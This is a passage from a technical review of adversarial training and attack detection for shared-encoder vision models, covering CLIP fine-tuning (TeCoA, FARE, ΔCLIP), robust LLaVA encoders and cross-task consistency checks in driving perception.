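The networks above discard their auxiliary outputs, but *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (Sagduyu and Erpek, 2024) studied a classifier whose two outputs are both needed. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio technology for devices such as sensors and asset trackers. The classifier uses a short piece of signal to predict which of two devices is transmitting and whether the transmitter is genuine or an impostor. The impostor signals were synthetic imitations of real ones.

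The two tasks share only the network's first layer. Sagduyu and Erpek attacked the equally weighted sum of the two losses with one-step FGSM, then added attacked signals to the training data. They did test this defence on the two-task network, in a convolutional and a simpler feedforward version. They report the share of attacked signals that the network gets wrong, which the table converts to accuracy:

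| Network | Task | Clean: before, after defence | Attacked: before, after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Device | 94.76%, 89.42% | 9.45%, 93.88% |
| Convolutional | Impostor | 97.85%, 95.00% | 27.75%, 93.99% |
| Feedforward | Device | 92.01%, 89.21% | 7.11%, 89.95% |
| Feedforward | Impostor | 97.63%, 95.65% | 31.10%, 87.64% |

The defence seems to have restored both outputs but lowered clean accuracy by two to five points. In both networks, clean accuracy fell more for device identification than for impostor detection.

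The accuracy under attack is suspiciously high, however. After the defence, both networks identified devices more accurately on attacked signals than on clean ones. The single-task results show the same pattern, with a defended feedforward network misclassifying 0.02% of attacked signals and 2.94% of clean ones.

One likely reason is that the perturbation reveals the correct label. In a task with two classes, let $s(x)$ be the network's score for label +1 over −1. For a signal with label $y$, the FGSM perturbation is $-\varepsilon y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s)$. Similar signals with opposite labels therefore get nearly opposite perturbations, and the network can learn to read the label from the perturbation. The perturbation had about half the power of the signal, which would make this pattern easy to detect. Testing with a multi-step attack, or one that doesn't use the true label, would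 show how much of the robustness is real. Sagduyu and Erpek warn that the defence may not work against other types of attack.

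## One adversarially trained encoder for many tasks

Instead of training a shared backbone themselves, many developers now download a large image encoder, leave its parameters fixed, and train a small head for each task. An attack on the encoder can affect every system that uses it. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used PGD with a budget of 3/255 to attack four tasks that relied on DINOv2, a popular encoder. Classification accuracy fell from 94.89% to 0%, segmentation mIoU from 79.26 to 10.50, and the image retrieval score from 84.46 to 0.46. Depth error rose from 0.55 to 6.41.

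Making an encoder robust once might benefit all the task heads that use it. But the encoder's developer doesn't know which tasks it will serve, so the attacks used in training can't target those tasks, whereas the jointly trained networks on NYUv2 were trained against attacks on their own tasks.

### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Most of this research uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Its image encoder $\phi$ and text encoder $\psi$ turn an image and a matching text into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of texts such as "A photo of a cat" and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the specific classes. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass the features from CLIP's image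 encoder to a language model, which writes captions or answers questions.

Standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between images and texts, according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025). TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced, therefore uses the text embeddings of the class names $t_k$ as the classifier. For an image $x$ with the correct class $y$, the loss is

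$$L_{TeCoA} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, \psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, \psi(t_k))}}$$

Training updates only the image encoder to lower this loss. Robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. However, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA training used a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and two PGD steps.

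Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed an alternative called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image:

$$L_{FARE} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The permitted choices of $z$ include the unperturbed image, so a low loss means that the encoder is stable under attack and that its clean embeddings have hardly changed.

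FARE should preserve performance on more tasks for two reasons. First, TeCoA only requires an image to match its own class name better than the other ImageNet class names. If a photo shows a cat next to a sign, fine-tuning can discard the writing on the sign without raising the loss. FARE penalises any change in the embedding, whether or not ImageNet has a class for what it represents. Second, TeCoA's loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length. If TeCoA doubled the length of every embedding, zero-shot classification would not change, but LLaVA's language model would receive features twice as large as those it was trained on.

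Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that, for any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{FT}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{org}(x), \psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|\phi_{org}(x)\|_2}\, \big\|\phi_{FT}(x) - \phi_{org}(x)\big\|_2$$

where $\phi_{FT}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. This covers every possible class name, but only for images whose embeddings really did stay close. FARE trains on ImageNet photographs, so embeddings of very different images could still move a long way.

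### Results at both training budgets

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with both methods on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They then put each encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Each cell in the table gives the clean score, then the scores under attack at 2/255 and 4/255. Captioning scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. VQAv2 contains general questions about images, and TextVQA contains questions about text in images.

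| Encoder (training budget) | Zero-shot accuracy, 13 datasets | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 115.5, 4.0, 3.1 | 74.5, 2.9, 0.0 | 37.1, 0.5, 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0, 43.6, 27.0 | 98.4, 44.2, 30.3 | 66.9, 33.8, 21.8 | 24.1, 12.1, 8.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0, 43.1, 20.5 | 109.9, 53.6, 31.0 | 71.7, 34.9, 23.0 | 31.9, 14.7, 9.1 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2, 42.3, 31.9 | 88.3, 50.9, 35.3 | 63.2, 41.0, 31.7 | 20.7, 12.6, 9.3 |
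| FARE (4/255) | 61.1, 45.9, 32.4 | 102.4, 57.1, 40.9 | 68.3, 40.7, 30.5 | 27.6, 15.8, 10.9 |

When trained with the same perturbation budget, FARE always had the better clean score but was not always more robust. With training at 2/255, for example, TeCoA's zero-shot accuracy under the stronger attack was 6.5 points higher. The best evidence for FARE is that its 4/255 version beat TeCoA's 2/255 version on all 12 results in the table, so its advantage does not come only from trading robustness for clean accuracy.

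The zero-shot averages include PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images on which even the original CLIP scored 52.0%, little better than guessing. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, probably because it gave nearly every image the same answer. PCAM accounts for almost all of FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255. Without it, both average about 31% at that strength, while FARE's lead of about 3.6 points at 2/255 remains.

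Testing on ImageNet alone would have missed most of the loss in clean accuracy. TeCoA training at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered the average on the other 13 datasets by 13 points.

Both methods worked better against attacks meant to make LLaVA output a particular sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. At 4/255, these attacks succeeded on every image with the original CLIP and on none with either encoder trained at 4/255. The robust encoders also resisted attacks made on a different system. Images altered to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 when LLaVA also used the original CLIP, even though the two systems have different language models. LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

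### The tasks that lose most

The clean cost differed greatly between tasks. These are the relative losses compared with the original CLIP:

| Task | FARE (2/255) | FARE (4/255) | TeCoA (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 59% | 71% | 64% |
| Aircraft models | 16% | 31% | 63% |
| Flower species | 11% | 27% | 52% |
| Reading text (TextVQA) | 14% | 26% | 44% |
| Car models | 9% | 18% | 51% |
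| Captions (COCO) | 5% | 11% | 24% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Pet breeds | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 1% | 3% | 6% |

FARE lost the most accuracy on satellite images, which we would expect if it keeps embeddings close to the originals only for images similar to its training photographs. The other large losses were on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as small letters or the shape of a wing. Small perturbations can probably alter these details easily, so adversarial training would push the encoder to ignore them. An average over tasks can hide these losses, so it is a poor guide for a developer whose application needs to read signs.

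LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were in an image. On POPE, a test of such hallucinations, its score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP usually did worse than the original on natural variation in classification, segmentation and question answering.

Newer methods preserve the original encoder in other ways. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT, which matches the original model's predictions, and AdvFLYP, which matches both predictions and features while training on web image–text pairs. The paper's own method uses the text encoder's responses to set how far each image's features may move.

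### Does scale reduce the clean cost?

Fine-tuning on ImageNet exposes CLIP to far less variety than its original training did. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about a billion image–text pairs. The attack perturbs images so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them to the right ones. To save compute, the researchers began with small images and two-step PGD, then moved to larger images and up to four steps. Training still took about a week on a large cluster.

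The table compares the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with FARE trained at 4/255. The last two columns give clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack at 4/255:

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 70.8%, 35.4% | 74.8%, 60.0% |
| Car models | 79.4% | 63.8%, 12.7% | 91.7%, 88.0% |
| Aircraft models | 33.3% | 22.0%, 2.4% | 40.3%, 30.4% |
| Flower species | 78.2% | 58.0%, 12.2% | 77.0%, 66.8% |
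| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 76.3%, 27.2% | 95.1%, 68.0% |
| Satellite images | 61.4% | 18.2%, 11.1% | 37.8%, 5.0% |

ΔCLIP was far more robust than FARE on every dataset except satellite images, and its clean accuracy was often close to the original CLIP's or higher. But ΔCLIP is a larger model, trained on different data with additional synthetic captions. Data alone can make a large difference. For example, an ordinary CLIP model trained on another web dataset reached 89.6% accuracy at classifying car models, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size. Wang and colleagues did not compare ΔCLIP with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, so their results don't show how much adversarial pre-training reduced clean accuracy.

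In another large-scale experiment, the clean cost was higher than FARE's. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, took encoders that earlier researchers had trained adversarially on web data and then on ImageNet, and trained LLaVA's other parts around them in the usual way. With the largest encoder, the caption score on COCO under attack at 4/255 was 76.59, compared with 35.14 for FARE. But the clean score was 110.40, below FARE's 117.26 and the original CLIP's 126.49. On TextVQA, the clean score was only 24.34, compared with 33.40 for FARE and 44.08 for the original CLIP. The final training on ImageNet labels may have removed information about text, as TeCoA seems to do. (FARE's scores differ between papers partly because each group attacked its own random sample of images.)

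A year later, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) returned to the question of scale in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's and tested zero-shot accuracy under attack. Encoders pre-trained adversarially on web images and texts did well, while those trained only on ImageNet did not. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images with text matters more than scale alone. However, the ImageNet encoders also saw far less data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of text from that of scale. Separating them would require an encoder trained adversarially on web-scale images without text.

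Scale clearly improves robustness, but its effect on the clean cost depends on how the training is done and which task is measured.

### Heads trained on clean data

With FARE, LLaVA's language model never saw an attacked image, or even the new encoder, during training. Some robustness passed to it anyway. Wang and colleagues tested how much more a developer gains by training the rest of LLaVA on attacked images. Each cell gives the clean score and then the scores at 4/255 and 8/255:

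| Encoder | Training of the rest of LLaVA | COCO captions | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Clean | 121.7, 4.4, 2.6 | 71.5, 0.3, 0.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | Clean | 106.8, 52.8, 30.4 | 66.4, 30.5, 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | Clean | 120.1, 100.1, 76.4 | 74.8, 59.6, 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP | Adversarial, 4/255 | 116.6, 104.4, 79.8 | 73.8, 64.9, 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP | Adversarial, 8/255 | 108.6, 95.4, 81.3 | 69.5, 61.0, 52.4 |

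With clean training, the ΔCLIP version kept 83% of its caption score under attack at 4/255. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised the score under that attack by about four points but lowered the score on clean images by 3.5. Training at 8/255 helped more with questions under the strongest attack, raising the score from 41.1 to 52.4, but it lowered the clean score by 5.3 points. Some of these gains may come from the encoder, because the adversarial versions also updated it slowly.

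ΔCLIP uses larger images than the original CLIP model in the table, which favors ΔCLIP in the clean-image comparison. Compared with a CLIP model that takes images of the same size, ΔCLIP with clean training scored slightly lower on VQAv2 (75.9 against 76.6) and TextVQA (45.1 against 46.1).

Robust heads cannot make up for a fragile encoder. When Wang and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with the original CLIP, the model collapsed. Malik and colleagues found in 2026 that the same approach worsened both clean and robust performance, while starting from a robust encoder improved captions under attack by 1.9 points and question answering by 4.3. A likely reason is that an attacker can make a fragile encoder produce almost the same features for a picture of a dog as for a picture of a train, so no head can tell them apart, however it was trained.

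Adding a fragile encoder to a robust one has a similar effect. Malik and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA on captioning under a weaker attack, at 4/255. It scored 93.21 with their largest robust encoder, 12.35 with the original CLIP, and 18.07 with both. Adding the original CLIP restored clean performance but gave the attacker an easy way to change the language model's input.

### Classification, segmentation and depth

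Captions and questions both go through a language model. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested whether one robust encoder could protect the more varied outputs of a typical multi-task network. They fine-tuned DINO, an encoder trained without labels, using a method called DeACL. With $f$ for the original encoder, $f_R$ for the robust one and $d$ for cosine distance, the loss is

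$$L = d\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(f_R(x_{adv}), f_R(x)\big), \qquad \gamma = 2$$

The first term preserves the clean features, and the second keeps the features stable under attack. They then trained a linear head for each task on clean images. An embedding attack tried to move the features as far as possible, while a task attack used PGD, or SegPGD for segmentation, to raise the task's own loss:

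| Task | Encoder | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Original | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| | Robust | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| STL-10, accuracy | Original | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| | Robust | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | Original | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| | Robust | 36 | 31 | 3 |
| Pascal VOC, mIoU | Original | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| | Robust | 51 | 30 | 2 |
| NYUv2, depth error | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
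| | Robust | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

The robust encoder withstood the embedding attack fairly well but gave almost no protection against attacks on the tasks. It also lost more clean performance on segmentation and depth than on classification. mIoU fell by 20% on Cityscapes and 9% on Pascal VOC, and depth error rose by 11%, while accuracy fell by 3% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on STL-10.

Resistance to one attack did not carry over to the other because a head's score depends on both how far the features move and in which direction. For a linear head with weights $w$, a change $\Delta$ in the features changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta$. An embedding attack might move the features by 1.0 in a direction that barely affects the score, while a task attack can do more harm by moving them 0.3 in the direction that separates cats from dogs. Testing with embedding attacks alone would therefore make the encoder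 look much safer than it is.

This seems to contradict the results for FARE and ΔCLIP, which kept much of their performance under task attacks. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained at 4/255 and attacked at 8/255, but this difference in budget may not fully explain the contradiction. The FARE encoder that Wang and colleagues tested was also trained at 4/255, and LLaVA with that encoder still scored 30.4 on captions under attack at 8/255. How the training attacks are made may matter more. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe DeACL as making its attacked images with the original encoder, so the robust encoder never trains against attacks on its own weaknesses. Testing FARE or ΔCLIP with segmentation and depth heads would show whether a better encoder can protect these tasks.

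Belousov and colleagues argue that adversarial training is incompatible with a frozen encoder and process the image instead. FARE is a counterexample, at least for CLIP, because developers can swap it into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The alternative that Belousov and colleagues propose is dithering, which reduces each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over nearby pixels. With three levels and a blur, DINOv2 had these results under SIA, an attack designed to survive changes to the image:

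| Task | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.89% | 90.83% | 79.55% |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 79.26 | 72.12 | 64.58 |
| Depth error | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

These figures are probably too optimistic. Under PGD, a blur alone gave 88.60% classification accuracy, almost the same as dithering and blur together (88.99%). Belousov and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which accounts for the dithering but apparently not the blur. An attacker can compute exact gradients through a blur, so including it would be an easy way to strengthen the attack.

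### What theory promises for a new task

*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* proves a bound on how well a shared backbone can protect a new task that has little data. The developer first adversarially trains the backbone and one head per task on $t$ source tasks, with $n$ examples each, then freezes the backbone and adversarially trains a new head on $m$ examples of the new task.

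The bound makes three main assumptions about the tasks:

- All the tasks, including the new one, have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in the answers.
- Some single backbone, combined with a simple head for each task, is the best available predictor for all of them.
- The source tasks are diverse enough that a backbone that serves them well under attack also serves the new task well.

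The third assumption, stated precisely, uses two numbers, $\nu$ and $\kappa$. If a backbone's average robust loss on the source tasks exceeds the best possible by $a$, then its robust loss on the new task, with the best head, exceeds the best possible by at most $a/\nu + \kappa$. For example, with $\nu = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.02$, an excess of 0.03 on the source tasks means an excess of at most 0.08 on the new one.

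Apart from constants and logarithms, the new task's robust loss then exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_{head}}{n} + \frac{d\,C_{backbone}}{nt}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,C_{head}}{m}} \;+\; \kappa$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values, $k$ is the number of features, and each $C$ measures how complex that part of the network is. The backbone is the hardest part to learn, but its term is divided by $nt$, the total number of source examples. The new task's examples only have to determine a simple head. The attack also adds less to the amount of data the head needs, because the head's term contains $k$ instead of $d$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, while an encoder might produce about 1,000 features, so the square root of the dimension falls from about 388 to 32.

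If some predictor in the chosen class has zero robust loss on every task, a second version of the bound shrinks faster, so four times as many examples cut the excess to about a quarter instead of a half.

The bound doesn't explain the results for FARE or ΔCLIP with clean heads, because it requires adversarial training of the new head. It also doesn't cover clean accuracy. Because it assumes identical inputs, it doesn't apply to moving from everyday photographs to satellite images, where even ΔCLIP was fragile. Even when the bound applies, a robust loss close to the best possible may still be too high to give much protection.

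Choosing the source tasks is also difficult, because nobody can check the diversity condition directly without knowing the ideal backbone and heads. The paper leaves open how to select the most useful tasks. For developers who already know which outputs they need, Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest adversarial tuning for each task as well as training on attacked embeddings.

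## Comparing task outputs to detect attacks

Instead of using adversarial training, a defender can leave the network unchanged and flag inputs for which its task outputs contradict each other. *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an object detector that finds a ball where a depth estimator finds a flat surface, so at least one of them must be wrong. This approach looks especially promising against selective attacks, which damage one task's output and leave the others intact, because the intact outputs should then contradict the damaged one.

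Task outputs sometimes contradict each other without any attack. Zamir and colleagues found that the outputs of a shared encoder are not automatically consistent, because ordinary training doesn't require them to agree. A consistency check therefore needs a threshold that allows for normal disagreement.

### Matching boxes with masks

Chen and colleagues compare an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object with a labelled mask. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 50%. If $M$ is the number of matches, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes with a match and the share of masks with one:

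$$C = \frac{2\, C_{det}\, C_{seg}}{C_{det} + C_{seg}} = \frac{2M}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}, \qquad C_{det} = \frac{M}{N_{det}}, \quad C_{seg} = \frac{M}{N_{seg}}$$

Suppose the object detector outputs 10 boxes and the segmentation model outputs 8 masks for a clean image, and 7 of them match. The matched shares are 0.70 of the boxes and 0.875 of the masks, and the score is (2 × 7)/(10 + 8), or 0.78. An attack then makes the detector output 30 boxes, while the segmentation model outputs 10 masks and only 2 match. The score falls to (2 × 2)/(30 + 10), or 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the check would accept the clean image and flag the attacked one.

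Because the score covers the whole image, it can miss a small but dangerous error. If 10 boxes match 10 masks and an attack hides one pedestrian from the object detector, the score is still 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the 0.91 that one pair of models averaged on clean images. The formula also gives no score when neither model finds anything, so an attack that hid every object from both models would look the same as an empty road.

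### Thirty pairs of models

Chen and colleagues, who first presented this work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, tested 30 pairs of models, each combining one of six object detectors with one of five segmentation models. They used 1,000 images from BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes, and attacked one model at a time with 40-step PGD and a budget of 16/255. They measured detection by AUC, which here is the probability that a random clean image has a higher consistency score than a random attacked one. The AUC was above 85% for every pair, above 95% for most and 99.9% for the best.

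A detector with an AUC of 95% can still miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images would catch about 43% of attacks at an AUC of 85%, 75% at 95%, and 99.7% at 99.9%.

The best pairs were ones in which an attack on either model badly damaged both. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy measure for these tasks that runs from 0 to 100:

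| Model and backbone | Clean | Attack on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Attack on Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (detection) | 30.2 | 0.18 | 8.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 (segmentation) | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin (detection) | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin (segmentation) | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The two ResNet-50 models have the same type of backbone but share no weights. An attack on the object detector reduced its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 1.5. The check still detected the attack because the two models made different errors. The object detector reported far more nonexistent objects than the segmentation model did, especially riders and motorcycles.

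Similar models also agree more on clean images, which makes an attack easier to notice. Mask2Former reports many nonexistent objects even without an attack, so pairs that include it already agree less, and an attack can lower their agreement by less. An earlier method, *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, compares two image classifiers with deliberately different architectures, on the reasoning that an attack will affect them differently. The results on driving images suggest that this approach does not apply to pairs of models that perform different tasks.

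The attack budget was large, about twice the size at which changes become noticeable on a screen. Chen and colleagues report that their check became less accurate as the budget shrank, although weaker attacks still did damage. An attack with a budget of four levels lowered the ResNet-50 object detector's mAP from 30.2 to 18.7.

### Attacks on both models and on the check

The main experiment attacked one model at a time, but Chen and colleagues also tried two stronger attacks on a single pair. A joint attack raised the sum of both models' losses. An adaptive attack also rewarded agreement between the models:

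$$L_{total} = \beta\, L_{con} + (1-\beta)(L_{det} + L_{seg})$$

$L_{con}$ is the cosine similarity between the two models' candidate objects, before they discard overlapping ones. The pair's average results were:

| Attack | Detection, mAP | Segmentation, mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
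| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Segmentation lost 64% of its mAP when Chen and colleagues attacked detection, and detection lost 39% when they attacked segmentation. They still describe the task that was not attacked as "relatively unaffected".

The adaptive attack closed about half of the gap between the single-model attacks and clean images, and still left both models almost useless. The check's AUC stayed at 0.95 even at $\beta = 0.995$, which gives agreement 199 times the weight of the task losses.

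This is encouraging, but a better attack could probably do more. The attack rewards similar candidate objects, while the check counts matches among the final objects. An attacker could also settle for less damage to get more agreement, for example by hiding the same pedestrian from both models and changing nothing else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's loss function could be improved. The two models they attacked had different types of backbone, so the test does not cover the similar pairs they recommend.

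### Comparing edges in a shared network

Because Chen and colleagues used separate models, their results may not apply to heads that share a backbone. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, had already tested a consistency check on a multi-task network with one ResNet-18 encoder and separate decoders for segmentation and depth. The edge of a car should appear in the image as a change in colour, in the segmentation as a change of label and in the depth map as a jump in distance. Their check measures how similar the edges in the image, segmentation and depth map are, pair by pair, and raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

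They set the thresholds so that the check wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. The table shows the percentage of images flagged under PGD at different strengths, apparently in intensity levels, on Cityscapes and on KITTI, another dataset of street scenes:

| Dataset | Attack raises | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Segmentation loss | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI | Depth loss | 5 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
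| KITTI | Both losses | 6 | 26 | 74 | 98 |
| KITTI | Both losses and edge agreement | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation loss | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Depth loss | 23 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Both losses | 39 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Both losses and edge agreement | 38 | 83 | 99 | 100 |

The check therefore works with a shared backbone, at least against strong attacks. Attacking both tasks made little difference to the detection rate. At a strength of two levels on KITTI, the check flagged attacked images about as often as clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD at four levels or less can badly mislead the network without triggering an alarm. They write that the check reliably detects all perturbations of eight levels or more, but on KITTI it missed more than a quarter of PGD attacks at eight levels.

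In the rows that include edge agreement, their adaptive attack had almost no effect on detection. They conclude that an attacker with full knowledge of the system cannot fool the check, but the attack may have been too weak. They tried only two weights for edge agreement, 0.01 and 1, and detection rates were nearly the same with both, which suggests that the added term barely influenced the perturbation. Chen and colleagues used a far larger relative weight, although the losses in the two studies may have different scales.

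Comparing the tasks' outputs with each other added little. Against one-step attacks on Cityscapes, the full check caught an average of 75% of attacked images across six attack strengths from 1 to 32, while comparing only the image with the depth map caught 73%. A single-task network could also use that simpler check.

Klingner and colleagues also trained the network with an added loss that rewards matching edges. This raised the average detection rate from 70% to 75% on Cityscapes and from 53% to 59% on KITTI. It did almost no harm to performance on clean images, since on KITTI segmentation mIoU rose from 50.1 to 51.6 and relative depth error rose only from 0.099 to 0.101.

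### Detection is not much easier than robustness

Later attacks have broken many proposed detectors of adversarial images. Tramèr (2021) helps explain why in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that if a classifier with a detector is robust to perturbations of size up to ε, it can be turned into a classifier without a detector that is robust to perturbations of size up to ε/2.

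The construction takes an image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2. If the original system accepts the image, the new classifier uses the system's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the attacked image for another image that the system accepts. At least one exists, because the clean image is within that distance. Every image in the search is within ε of the clean one, so any label the system gives an accepted image must be correct. The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no extra training data.

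A strong claim about detection therefore implies a strong claim about robustness. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget where the best existing classifier had 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

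The clean cost does not disappear either. Tramèr counts a false alarm on a clean image as an error, and by this measure the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for classifiers also applies to detectors. The theorem implies this for detectors facing twice the classifier's budget. (Tramèr's text says half, which seems to be a slip.)

The proof concerns classification, but the same argument works for boxes or depth maps once a developer decides how accurate an output must be to count as correct. A consistency check that was robust at 16 levels would imply usable outputs at eight levels without any alarm, which would be remarkable for an ordinary network. The check would also have to handle every weaker perturbation within the budget, which consistency checks tend to miss.

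### False alarms and missing answers

The drawback of detection on clean images is false alarms rather than lost accuracy. Klingner and colleagues' network processes 20 images per second, so wrongly flagging 5% of clean images means about one false alarm per second of ordinary driving. Chen and colleagues emphasise AUC, which averages over all thresholds and does not show how many false alarms a working system would raise. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers monitoring methods for robots, recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the downsides of intervening, as well as by detection accuracy.

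Unusual conditions could cause more false alarms than occurred in the tests. On KITTI, the edge check flagged 96% of images with random noise at eight levels, a higher rate than for PGD. Zamir and colleagues found that disagreement between routes to the same prediction identified images unlike the training data with an AUC of 0.95. An alarm on such an image doesn't mean anyone attacked the system, but it may still be useful because disagreement also correlated with error (0.67).

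Flagging an image also does not correct the network's output, which makes one comparison by Chen and colleagues misleading. They report a "detection rate" of 99.9% for their own check and 19% for RobustDet, a defence that adjusts the network's filters according to whether the image looks attacked. But the 99.9% is the share of attacked images that the check flagged, while the 19% is the share for which RobustDet's output agreed well enough with the correct answers. Adding RobustDet to their ResNet-50 object detector raised its mAP under attack from 0.18 to 6.2 and lowered its clean mAP from 30.2 to 19.8.

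What the car should do after an alarm is largely untested. Chen and colleagues drove a test vehicle towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, the segmentation model still found it, and the check raised an alarm. The vehicle logged the alarm but did not pass it to the driving system.

Braking at every alarm would be dangerous if false alarms were common, and would let an attacker stop the car at will. As an alternative, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates several varied object detectors and uses their disagreement to recover objects that an attack has hidden. Running ten detectors continuously cut the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 images per second on one onboard computer, so another version starts them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

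Klingner and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining their check with robust training, so that the check catches strong perturbations and the network only has to withstand those below about four to eight levels. Robust training might make the check less effective, because a robust network's outputs change less under attack and so may be less inconsistent with each other.
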